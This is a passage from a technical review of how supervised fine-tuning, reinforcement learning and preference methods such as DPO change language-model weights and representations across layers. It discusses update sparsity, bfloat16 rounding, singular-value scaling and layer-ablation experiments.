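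The best layers to train may also depend on whether the model needs to apply what it learns to other tasks. *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them* (2025) describes training a 32-layer Phi-3 model on deliberately wrong arithmetic rules while keeping some layers frozen. With the deep layers frozen, the model still learned the rules but largely failed to apply them to word problems, and the gap between the two tests reached 80%. Freezing the early layers lowered performance on both tests by similar amounts.

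*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. The method compresses one part of the network to 4-bit precision, keeps the rest at 16-bit and measures the loss in performance, then does the reverse. The most important part varied with the combination of model and task. These results don't support training a fixed range of layers, though the middle layers are a reasonable place to start.

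### Almost every tensor changes, but not by much

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared eight released base models with their instruct versions, which developers have trained to follow instructions. Almost every tensor (a single array of weights) changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of 339 tensors stayed identical, both of them small bias vectors, and in Llama 3.1 8B none of the 291 did.

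Yet the average cosine similarity between the base and instruct versions of a layer was about 0.99 or higher throughout. The average relative size of the change was 0.6% in Mistral-7B v0.3, 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, 4.5% in Llama 3.1 8B and 15.6% in Llama 3.2 1B. Most of these models also went through preference training, so SFT isn't responsible for all of the change, though it may well be responsible for most of it, as it was in Altaf's stage-by-stage figures for OLMo 2 1B.

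Wang's figures also complicate the claim that weight changes grow towards the output, since every layer of Llama 3.1 8B changed by between 4% and 5%. This may be because Wang's measure, unlike the one Zhao and colleagues used, divides the change by the size of the original weights. The training recipes also differed. For now, the evidence that SFT changes the last layers most is stronger for representations than for weights.

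Zhao and colleagues suggest that the last layers change most because the training signal weakens as it travels back from the output. Wang tested a simple version of this idea on Gemma 2 2B by measuring each layer's gradient on 12 short texts and comparing it with how far the layer's direction had shifted. The correlation was −0.12, and the gradients were largest in the middle of the network. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the texts weren't the model's real fine-tuning data. Gemma is also an awkward test case because its largest changes are in the middle layers by relative size but near the output by cosine, and the two measures should roughly agree for changes this small.

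Two networks can behave the same and still have a low cosine between their weights. Wang reordered the neurons in one MLP of Qwen2.5-1.5B without changing the function it computed, and its cosine with the instruct version fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. The high cosines between real base and instruct models therefore show that post-training left the neurons in place and adjusted them slightly.

The small changes that post-training makes to the layers evidently account for much of the chat behaviour, which multiple-choice tests mostly don't measure. Wang replaced layers of the instruct models with the corresponding base layers, keeping the instruct version's embeddings and output matrix. With all 28 layers replaced, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 101–103% of its original results on four multiple-choice benchmarks. But when Mistral-7B with base layers generated free-form text, it tended to continue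 the prompt instead of answering in the instruction-following format.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the model with the largest changes, the first and last layers were harder to replace than the others. Wang blended one layer at a time towards its base version and measured the loss on Wikipedia text. Blending the last layer raised the loss by up to 2.76 nats and blending the first raised it by 0.15, while blending any layer between them had almost no effect. In four other instruct models, blending a single layer never raised the loss by more than 0.007 nats. The last layers can therefore be sensitive to replacement even if they aren't the best place to train.

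More training can move a model much further from its base. Alibaba made the Coder and Math versions of Qwen2.5 by continuing pretraining on specialised text, and the four that Wang examined had cosine similarities of only 0.53 to 0.75 with their base models. SFT uses nearly the same loss as pretraining, so instruct models probably change little because they received little training, rather than because of the form of the loss.

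Small changes in activation vectors can also correspond to larger changes in the features they represent. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned an instruction-tuned model, Gemma 3 1B, separately on four tasks. The cosine between activations before and after training was at least 0.96 at all three layers tested. Chopra then passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For a language inference task, the cosine between the feature representations before and after training was 0.874 at layer 7, 0.830 at layer 13 and 0.557 at layer 22 of 26.

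These features switch on only above a threshold, so a slight shift in the activations can turn many of them on or off. A random shift of the same size might have a similar effect. Chopra's figures don't establish that SFT rewrote particular concepts, but they are a good reason not to assume that a cosine similarity of 0.96 means nothing changed.

### Uniform scaling and matching rotations

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) looked for a pattern in these small changes by applying SVD to the full weight matrices instead of the updates. It compared base models with their instruct versions and with reasoning models. The reasoning models had also been trained with a form of SFT, using long worked solutions written by a stronger model.

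In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, instruction tuning multiplied nearly all the singular values, or strengths, by about 0.90 to 0.91, in every layer and every type of matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B the factor was about 0.996, so the values hardly changed. The reasoning models had similar near-uniform scaling, except that the singular values of the attention output matrices grew by a factor of 1.36 to 1.41.

The second finding concerns the singular vectors, the directions themselves. Post-training rotated the input and output directions of each matrix by nearly the same amount. If $W_{\text{base}} = U\Sigma V^\top$, He and Cao approximate the trained matrix as

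$$W_{\text{post}} \approx (UQ)\,(\alpha\Sigma)\,(VQ)^\top$$

where $\alpha$ is the scaling factor and the same rotation $Q$ appears on both sides.

To test the scaling, they replaced the trained models' singular values with those of the base model, multiplied by a rounded $\alpha$. With this change, the score of the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 85.1% to 85.6% on GSM8K and from 65.5% to 61.7% on MATH-500, a harder set of problems. Using singular values from a different pretrained model reduced both scores to zero. Training had therefore kept the overall pattern of singular values that the model needs.

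The same replacement raised the reasoning model's GSM8K score from 62.9% to 69.5%. He and Cao think it may have removed noise. Alternatively, the score may have risen because more answers finished within the 1,024-token limit, since the altered model's answers averaged 427 tokens instead of 540.

He and Cao interpret the scaling as a temperature control that makes attention more or less concentrated. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, would also reduce all the singular values by the same factor, but it wouldn't explain the enlarged output matrices.

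To show that the rotations matter, they undid the rotation on only the output side of every attention matrix. They then applied the input side's rotation to the output side, to see whether it could replace the original one. The table gives the results, in per cent, for the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.1 | 65.5 | 48.0 | 30.4 |
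| Output-side rotation undone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input-side rotation used for both | 84.5 | 66.2 | 41.3 | 27.7 |

The model produced nonsense when the rotation was undone on one side. When the rotations matched, it recovered almost completely on mathematics and less completely on MMLU. This is convincing evidence that the two sides have to match. He and Cao go further and conclude that the rotations encode the core of what the model learned in post-training.

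A small example shows why that doesn't follow. Rotating both sets of singular vectors of the 2 × 2 identity matrix $I$ by 90 degrees gives $QIQ^\top = I$, so the matrix is unchanged and the rotation reflects no learning. Undoing only the right-hand rotation leaves $Q$, which turns the input $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$. Undoing the rotation on one side can therefore drastically change a matrix's output even when the full rotation had no effect.

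Something similar happens whenever singular values are close together, as many are in a large matrix. Even a tiny update can then rotate the singular vectors a long way, and it rotates both sides by nearly the same amount. Matching rotations are therefore partly to be expected from any small change. He and Cao's comparison with a different pretrained model doesn't rule this out, because that model's weights are much further away. A random update of the same size would be a better control. The recovered benchmark scores don't rule it out either, since Wang's instruct models often kept their scores with base layers in place.

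He and Cao report the same two patterns after reinforcement learning with PPO and GRPO. Whatever causes them, they aren't a signature of SFT.

### Mathematics depends on the same layers before and after

If post-training leaves the base structure in place, the layers that a skill depends on should stay the same. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing one layer at a time and measuring accuracy. To remove a layer, they set all its attention and MLP weights to zero, so that the residual stream passed through it unchanged. They tested base, instruct, distilled and reinforcement-learning versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

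In the Qwen models, mathematics depended most on layer 23 of 28. In the Llama models it depended on layers 15 and 18 of 32. Removing these layers cut accuracy by 60–80%, and the same layers stood out in all four versions and at every level of difficulty. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, removing a layer generally cost no more than 10–30%, and no particular layer stood out. (Removing one of the first layers could stop a model from writing coherent text at all.)

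The damage was quite specific. Without layer 23, the base Qwen model still set out a word problem in fluent steps, but it calculated 120 ÷ 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. At Llama's layer 18, removing the MLP alone caused nearly all the damage, while at Qwen's layer 23 both attention and the MLP contributed.

The comparison involving DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model is stronger than it looks, because DeepSeek built that model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already gone through continued pretraining. Wang found that this kind of training changes the weights a lot, with a cosine of about 0.53 for the 1.5B Math version. The dependence on layer 23 seems to have persisted through that training as well.

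Still, a layer can be essential for a skill without being where fine-tuning improved it. Llama's critical layers are 50–60% of the way through the network, close to the depth where Harada and colleagues found the strongest correlation with improvement. Qwen's critical layer is at about 85%, so the match doesn't hold in general. Zeroing a whole layer could also miss a change in how the layer works if the model needs that layer both before and after fine-tuning.

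### The wrapper account and how it has held up

These results fit an earlier proposal in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's existing capabilities intact and adds a small transformation on top, called a wrapper. If the pretrained capability computes $f(x)$, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is the wrapper.

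They worked with small artificial models because they could know exactly what each one had learned. In one experiment they built a transformer that counts how often one letter appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the training data, the second letter always appeared $q$ more times than the first. A model can get those examples right by counting the old letter and adding $q$:

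$$\text{count}_{\text{new}}(x) = \text{count}_{\text{old}}(x) + q$$

This shortcut fails on strings where the relationship doesn't hold. The paper also studies small transformers trained on strings from an artificial grammar and checks its conclusions on language models trained on simple children's stories.

Jain and colleagues found wrappers in a few places in the network, often in its second half. Removing a few weights or neurons could make the model perform its original task again. A linear probe could still recover the original answer from the activations, and a few steps of further training on the old data revived the original skill. *TuCo* (2025), a later paper on measuring the effect of fine-tuning on individual answers, describes wrappers as usually concentrated in a small part of the network and easy to remove.

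The claim that capabilities persist has held up well in larger models, as the work on critical layers shows. It also helps explain why small datasets can be effective. Harada and colleagues found no consistent accuracy advantage from 20,000 examples over 1,000. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that SFT on 1,000 examples was enough to match o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and argues that the training taught the model to write out reasoning it could already do. It also argues that no amount of post-training can produce a capability that pretraining didn't supply.

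*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, fine-tuning can learn a feature that was absent from pretraining while keeping the useful old ones. Neural networks are therefore not always limited to the features they learned in pretraining. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the size of the input. Two-layer networks are much simpler than language models, however, and the proof doesn't establish how often such learning happens in practice.

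The claim that wrappers are localised has less support in large models. Jain and colleagues mostly fine-tuned a model on one narrow task, where a single correction could be enough. An instruct model has to learn many behaviours, and post-training changes nearly all of its tensors. A few of those changes might still account for most of the new behaviour, but showing that would require pruning or transplant experiments like those of Sun and colleagues. Their candidate neurons were in the early layers, not the second half of the network.

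Some fine-tuned capabilities are easier to remove than others. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that two models can perform equally well on a skill at the end of training but differ greatly in how well they retain it under later fine-tuning, depending on when and how they learned it.

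## Where does reinforcement learning change the network?

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights far less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, and it spreads the change fairly evenly over layers and matrices. In many released models, most of the stored weights are the same before and after it. The evidence mostly favours the explanation that training changes nearly all the weights, but most of them by amounts too small for the number format to record, over the explanation that it acts on only a small part of the network. However, the changes that do show up are not randomly placed.

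Almost all of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), usually on mathematics or code. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is older, but researchers have studied its effect on weights much less.

### Most stored weights stay the same

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models before and after each stage of post-training. They measured update sparsity, the share of weights that a stage leaves unchanged, and counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning and preference training left 68.5–96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6–15% for SFT. The table gives some of their results, along with the figures for a much stricter tolerance.

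| Model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance $10^{-5}$ | Unchanged, tolerance $10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Mistral ORPO-beta 7B | ORPO | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |

PRIME is a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps of an answer. The highest figure, for KTO, falls by 24 percentage points under the strict tolerance, so the top of the range depends heavily on the definition of "unchanged". The bottom is also uncertain, because another ORPO model, listed only in the appendix, had 53.2% of its weights unchanged even under the loose tolerance. Still, all these figures are far above those for SFT. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% of its weights unchanged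 through about 8,000 steps of GRPO, so short training doesn't fully explain the high figures.

In the DPO and PRIME models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, all the attention and MLP matrices had a similar share of unchanged weights, so these weights weren't concentrated in particular layers. The normalisation weights were the exception and hardly changed at all.

The updates change few weights but have nearly full rank, averaging 99.2–99.8% of the maximum. Scattered changes produce high rank almost automatically. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose only nonzero entries are the 4,096 on its diagonal has full rank, even though 99.98% of its entries are zero.

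### Training only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues next tested whether the changed weights were enough on their own. They marked every weight that full training had changed, went back to the starting model and repeated the run on the same data with all the other weights frozen:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if full training changed weight } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad g \;\leftarrow\; m \odot g$$

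Here $g$ is the gradient at each step, and $\odot$ multiplies it by the mask $m$ entry by entry. The restricted runs scored slightly higher on average than the full ones, at 41.9% against 40.3% for DPO and 72.2% against 69.8% for PRIME. For DPO, 94.0% of the final weights matched those from full training, and for PRIME, 90.5% did. With a tolerance of 0.0001, they all matched.

The accuracy result is more impressive than the match between the weights. Frozen weights match by construction, because the mask excludes only weights that full training didn't change. If about a fifth of the weights were trainable, as the released versions suggest, then roughly a third or more of the trainable ones ended up with different values. A tolerance of 0.0001 is also generous, because at the peak learning rate of 0.0000005, a weight would need about 200 full-sized steps in the same direction to move that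 far. The paper doesn't report a control run that trained an equally large random set of weights, which would show how much the choice of weights mattered.

The same weights tend to change in different runs. When only the random seed differed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues also compared a DPO run with a PRIME run that used different data and a different seed. The weights that changed in both runs made up 59% of those changed by DPO and 33% of those changed by PRIME, compared with 23% and 13% expected by chance. So which weights change depends partly on the starting model.

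### How rounding hides small changes

Developers usually store language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. It has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are

$$\frac{1/64}{128} = \frac{1}{8192} \approx 0.00012$$

apart. At a learning rate of 0.000003, the Adam optimiser typically moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step. The stored value changes only after the weight has moved roughly half the gap, or 0.00006, which takes about 20 steps in the same direction. Training programs usually keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, so these small steps can accumulate. If later steps cancel earlier ones, the bfloat16 value may never change, although the weight received an update every time.

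The gaps grow with the size of the weight. The table gives the approximate number of full-sized steps needed to change the stored value, at a learning rate typical of reinforcement learning and at a higher rate that Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) needed for SFT in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*.

| Weight | Gap between bfloat16 values | Steps at 0.000003 | Steps at 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0000038 | 1 | 1 |
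| 0.002 | 0.000015 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.0078 | 1,300 | 80 |

This accounts for several details of the sparsity results. Normalisation weights are often much larger than other weights, which may be why they hardly seem to change. For weights below about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so the loose tolerance in Mukherjee and colleagues' main results misses some real changes. SFT can look dense just because its learning rate is higher.

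In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured this effect during training. They wanted to send less data between machines by transmitting only the weights whose bfloat16 values had changed. They used GRPO to train five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, at a learning rate of 0.000003. Each step left about 99% of the bfloat16 weights unchanged, even though about 99% of the weights had received a nonzero gradient.

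Miahi and Belilovsky measured the gradients directly and found hardly any that were zero. Though they studied different models, their result undermines one of Mukherjee and colleagues' interpretations. From 21 saved checkpoints of a PRIME run, Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that about 72% of the weights were never updated, 8% received updates that cancelled out, and 20% made up the active subnetwork. But in saved bfloat16 checkpoints, a weight that had no gradient looks the same as one whose updates were too small to register.

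Two further tests support the rounding explanation. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate in *The Path Not Taken*, most of the sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that sparsity vanishes or nearly vanishes when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout, a result cited in both *The Path Not Taken* and Miahi and Belilovsky's paper.

### Does the training data matter too?

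Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on data that resembles what the model would write anyway. They reason that a model needs only a small change to learn from an answer it already gives a high probability. Reinforcement learning usually uses such data because the model trains on its own answers.

Their best evidence comes from cases where the method and the data predict opposite results. SFT on correct answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. DPO on preference data left only about 7–8% unchanged when the model hadn't first gone through SFT on similar data. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping, which both limit how far the model moves, made little difference. With them, 69.8% of the weights stayed unchanged, compared with 68.8% without.

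These results are compatible with the rounding explanation. Rounding explains how a weight can receive gradients and still keep its stored value, while the data may affect how consistently those gradients push in one direction, and therefore how far the weight moves. But the comparisons rely partly on released models that other groups trained with their own settings, so differences in learning rate or training length could account for some of the gap. A better test would vary only the data, keep the learning rate and number of steps fixed, and measure the change in 32-bit precision.

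Miahi and Belilovsky tested a narrower version of the data explanation by training the model on answers from an older version of itself. Even when they refreshed the answers only every 32 steps, more than 98.5% of the weights stayed the same at each step. High sparsity therefore doesn't require answers from the current model, though a model from 31 steps earlier is still very similar to it.

### Does RLVR avoid the main directions of the weights?

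Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding makes the updates look sparse, but argue that it also reveals a real bias in where RLVR makes changes. In their account, these changes avoid the directions in which the pretrained weight matrices act most strongly, while SFT's changes concentrate in them.

They first replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.1% of its size. For ordinary bfloat16 values, this is the same as checking whether the stored numbers are identical. A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 would treat 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, although more than a hundred bfloat16 values lie between them.

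With the relative test, RLVR left 36–92% of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6–19%. The most useful comparison is between two models trained separately from Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, and GRPO left 68.3%. The lowest figures for RLVR came from unusually long runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which fits the idea that small updates eventually add up to visible changes.

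Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three "gates". The first is a limit on how much each step changes the model's answers, which they call the KL anchor. For a small weight change $\Delta$, the KL divergence between the new and old answer probabilities is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F \Delta$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how sensitive those probabilities are to each direction of weight change. If the divergence is at most $K$ and the sensitivity is at least $\mu$ in every direction that training uses, then to a close approximation

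$$\|\Delta\| \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning keeps $K$ small because it reweights the model's own answers instead of training the model to match answers from another source. They argue that this also holds in runs without an explicit KL penalty, because the algorithm's clipping rule still limits each step.

The KL anchor limits the distance, while the model's geometry influences the direction. Pretrained matrices have some directions with much larger singular values than the rest. For an original matrix $W$ and a small update $\Delta W$, standard results give

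$$|\sigma_k(W+\Delta W)-\sigma_k(W)| \le \|\Delta W\|_2, \qquad \sin\theta_k \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k(W)-\sigma_{k+1}(W)}$$

where $\theta_k$ is the largest angle by which the space of the top $k$ directions rotates, and $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the update's largest singular value. A small update therefore can't change the main strengths much, and can't rotate the main directions much if there is a clear gap below them. Zhu and colleagues propose that the steps end up in directions where the model's behaviour is less sensitive, away from the strongest ones. The last gate is precision: bfloat16 then hides the smallest changes, which makes the pattern look like sparsity.

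The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish the preference because the bounds apply to any small update, including one from SFT at a low learning rate. So the finding that RLVR barely rotates the main directions, while SFT rotates them considerably, might reflect only the size of the updates.

Zhu and colleagues looked for avoidance directly by measuring how much RLVR's changes overlapped with "principal weights", the entries that are largest after reducing a matrix to its strongest directions. The changes overlapped with these weights less than expected by chance, and with low-magnitude weights more. But rounding alone could produce this pattern, because principal weights tend to be large and the same step is less likely to change the stored value of a large weight. The overlap fell further when they excluded principal weights that also had low magnitude, which is also expected from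 rounding.

A training experiment by Zhu and colleagues is more persuasive. They trained only some of the weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
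| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Low-magnitude | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or low-magnitude | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst result and moved the model's answers away from the starting point most slowly. The choice of weights seems to matter, since the selected 74% beat a random 74% at both points. However, the gap between principal and non-principal weights was only about 1.5 percentage points. Rounding could also contribute to this gap, because when the trainable weights are mostly large, more of their updates disappear before the next forward pass.

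Another experiment links the location of the changes to the pretrained weights. In Qwen3-4B-Base, Zhu and colleagues rotated some attention matrices and reordered attention heads without changing the model's function. After training, the overlap with changes from an ordinary run fell to chance level in the altered layers and stayed high elsewhere. The location of the changes therefore does not depend only on fixed positions in a matrix. But the rotation also changed which weights were large or small, and reordering heads would move any positions prone to change along with them. The result is consistent with sensitivity to geometry, weight size or both.

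### SFT and GRPO on the same problems

Rajani and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training OLMo 2 7B Instruct twice on school-level mathematics questions, once with GRPO on its own answers and once with SFT on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They kept the batch size, learning rate schedule, random seed and number of questions the same where possible, and allowed all weights to change.

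Both methods changed the query and key matrices most, especially in the middle layers. The value and output matrices changed less, so training may have affected attention patterns more than the information attention passes on. SFT also made relatively large changes to the middle-layer MLPs.

The GRPO changes were much smaller, ranging from about 0.00105 to 0.0014 across the matrices on the same normalised scale, compared with 0.04 to 0.07 for SFT. The SFT changes were roughly 40 to 50 times larger, but SFT's learning rate was also 50 times higher, which Rajani and colleagues call an important confound. They tried higher rates for GRPO, but training became unstable and performance fell below that of the original model.

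Under GRPO, the query and key matrices changed most, but only by about a third more than the matrices that changed least. This narrow range also helps reconcile these results with the even spread of changes that Mukherjee and colleagues found. Some of the difference between matrices could come from rounding, since both runs used bfloat16 and the GRPO learning rate was just 0.000001.

GRPO raised the score on MATH-500 from 35% to 40%, while three passes of SFT raised it to 42%. But SFT lowered accuracy on the easier GSM8K problems from 80% to 56%, while GRPO lowered it only to 78%. MMLU scores fell from 62% to 58% after SFT and to 59% after GRPO.

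Rajani and colleagues suspected that changes to the middle-layer MLPs had damaged stored knowledge, so they repeated SFT with those MLPs frozen. The score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 25% to 36%, but the MMLU score slipped to 57%. In another run, they trained only the query and key matrices, and the MATH-500 score fell to 34%, slightly below the original model's. Training only the matrices that had changed most was therefore not enough to produce the improvement, at least in SFT. The researchers didn't run the same test for GRPO. The comparison also used a single model that had already gone through RLVR, so the small differences need to be replicated.

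The methods also differ in how much they change the model's next-token probabilities. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared these probabilities before and after training Qwen2.5-32B, on the same text, taken from the trained model's answers to competition mathematics problems. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty, the probabilities were almost identical at more than 83% of positions. With a more restrictive GRPO recipe, that share exceeded 98%. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions.

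The improvement in performance depended on the few tokens that changed. When Meng and colleagues inserted a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the base model's answers, performance gradually rose to the trained model's level. Inserting the base model's choices into the trained model's answers removed the gain. Most of the trained model's new first choices already had a reasonable probability in the base model. At positions with large shifts under DAPO, only about 5% of them had an original probability below 1%.

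This token-level sparsity doesn't imply sparsity in the weights, or the reverse. Training could change every weight slightly and still alter only a few choices between tokens with similar probabilities. But the result helps explain how such small weight changes can improve reasoning. If the model was already close to choosing a better next step, a slight shift in probabilities could be enough to change its choice.

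### Training a single layer can be enough

A map of weight changes doesn't reveal which layers reinforcement learning needs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, addressed this by training one layer at a time and freezing the rest. They measured each layer's contribution as the fraction of the full improvement that it recovered:

$$C_\ell = \frac{A_\ell - A_0}{A_{\mathrm{full}} - A_0}$$

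Here $A_0$ is the original model's score, $A_{\mathrm{full}}$ is the score after training every layer, and $A_\ell$ is the score after training only layer $\ell$. If full training raised accuracy from 50% to 70% and training one layer alone raised it to 68%, that layer's contribution would be 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues trained seven Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with GRPO and two of its variants, on mathematics, code and tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Training a single layer could recover most of the improvement from training all layers, and sometimes exceeded it. The most effective layers to train were in the middle of the network, while those near the input and output contributed much less. The ranking of layers was similar across tasks, algorithms and the two model families.

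This is compatible with full training changing all layers about equally, because gradient descent adjusts every layer it can, whether or not the change is necessary. A contribution of 0.9 shows that a layer is sufficient on its own for most of the gain. Several layers can each be sufficient in this way, so the contributions needn't add up to 1.

Reinforcement learning may also need very few trainable parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 parameters, and to 95% by training 120. SFT reached 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. A whole layer of a 7-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than that, so it isn't very surprising that training one layer can be enough. It is more informative that the outer layers did worse, because every layer in these models has the same number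 of parameters and size therefore can't explain the difference.

The best layers to train may differ from the ones a skill depends on most. In Qwen2.5-7B, the layer that Nepal and colleagues found most important for mathematics is well past the middle of the network. Zhao and colleagues found a similar preference for middle layers in their adapter experiments with SFT, so the preference isn't unique to reinforcement learning.

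Gradients suggest that the changes are less concentrated. In the GRPO runs in *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026), the 30% of layers with the largest gradients accounted for 35.7% of the total signal, only slightly more than an equal share. Attention made up 52.2% and the MLPs 47.8%. Slightly reducing the trainable capacity of the layers with the smallest gradients left the training reward unchanged but lowered test accuracy, so a small gradient didn't mean that a layer was dispensable in that set-up.

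*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), however, reports that layers and matrices contribute very unevenly in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Choosing which matrices to train by how far their weights had moved worked better than training them all the same way. Both papers trained small adapters, so their results may not carry over to training all of a model's weights. Still, they suggest that gradient size, weight movement and usefulness are not interchangeable measures of importance.

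Changes in representations offer some support for the importance of the middle layers. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B through GRPO training on multi-turn games and found the largest reorganisation around layer 12 of 28. It used an F statistic to measure how clearly activations from different turns form separate groups. At layer 12 this statistic fell from 5,285 to 316, while activations became better organised by progress through the game. Separation by turn was strong again in later layers. SFT, by contrast, usually changes representations most near the output. However, the study covers only one small model and one kind of task, and a comparison with SFT on the same games would be more convincing.

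### Very little of this concerns RLHF

*The Path Not Taken* classifies two models based on Llama 3 8B Instruct as RLHF, but one was trained with DPO and the other with SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model. Both methods learn from fixed preference pairs, so neither model went through RLHF in the usual sense. Training left the models' singular values almost unchanged and rotated their main directions only slightly, much as in the RLVR models.

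The PPO result from Mukherjee and colleagues comes from Math-Shepherd, a model trained on mathematics with a method that works "without human annotations", according to the title of the paper that introduced it. The result therefore doesn't fill the gap in evidence about human feedback, although Miahi and Belilovsky cite it as evidence about "PPO-based RLHF".

The rounding argument should also apply to RLHF, because it depends on the size of the weights and updates, not on the source of the reward. An RLHF run with a low learning rate would probably leave many bfloat16 weights unchanged. There is much less reason to assume that it would concentrate its changes in the same layers or matrices as RLVR. Mathematics training rewards a correct final answer, often by shifting a few decisions along the way, whereas a reward model may give higher scores to a different tone, length or willingness to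 refuse across a whole answer. Testing this would require the weights from immediately before and after an RLHF stage, preferably alongside an RLVR run from the same starting point.

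## Where do DPO and other preference methods change the network?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes small changes throughout the network, and there is no convincing evidence that it acts on only a few layers. The best-understood case is a model trained with DPO to write less toxic text. The neurons that promote toxic words barely changed, and many tiny changes elsewhere kept the model from using those neurons. How DPO compares with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is less settled, because the models compared also differ in learning rate, amount of data or how much their behaviour changed. For most other preference methods, the main evidence on how they change representations comes from a single study of small adapters.

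### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model with 24 layers. They treated each MLP as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \mathrm{GeLU}(k_i \cdot x)$$

The key vector $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$, and the activation $m_i$ sets how much of the value vector $v_i$ the neuron adds to the residual stream. GeLU is a smooth function that passes large positive inputs through and turns most negative inputs into small negative numbers. Adding a value vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely.

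To find neurons that promote toxic language, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on last-layer activations to separate toxic comments from harmless ones, with 94% accuracy. They then took the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction, and the top ones promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the final residual stream cut the average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text from 0.453 to 0.305.

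They then applied DPO to pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation normally, and the rejected one while the probe steered it towards toxicity. After training on about 6,000 pairs, toxicity had fallen to 0.208. All the parameters, including the toxic value vectors, still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original versions, but the toxic neurons activated less.

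Lee and colleagues explain this with an offset, the difference between the two models' residual streams just before the MLP of layer $\ell$:

$$\delta_\ell = x_\ell^{\mathrm{DPO}} - x_\ell^{\mathrm{GPT2}}$$

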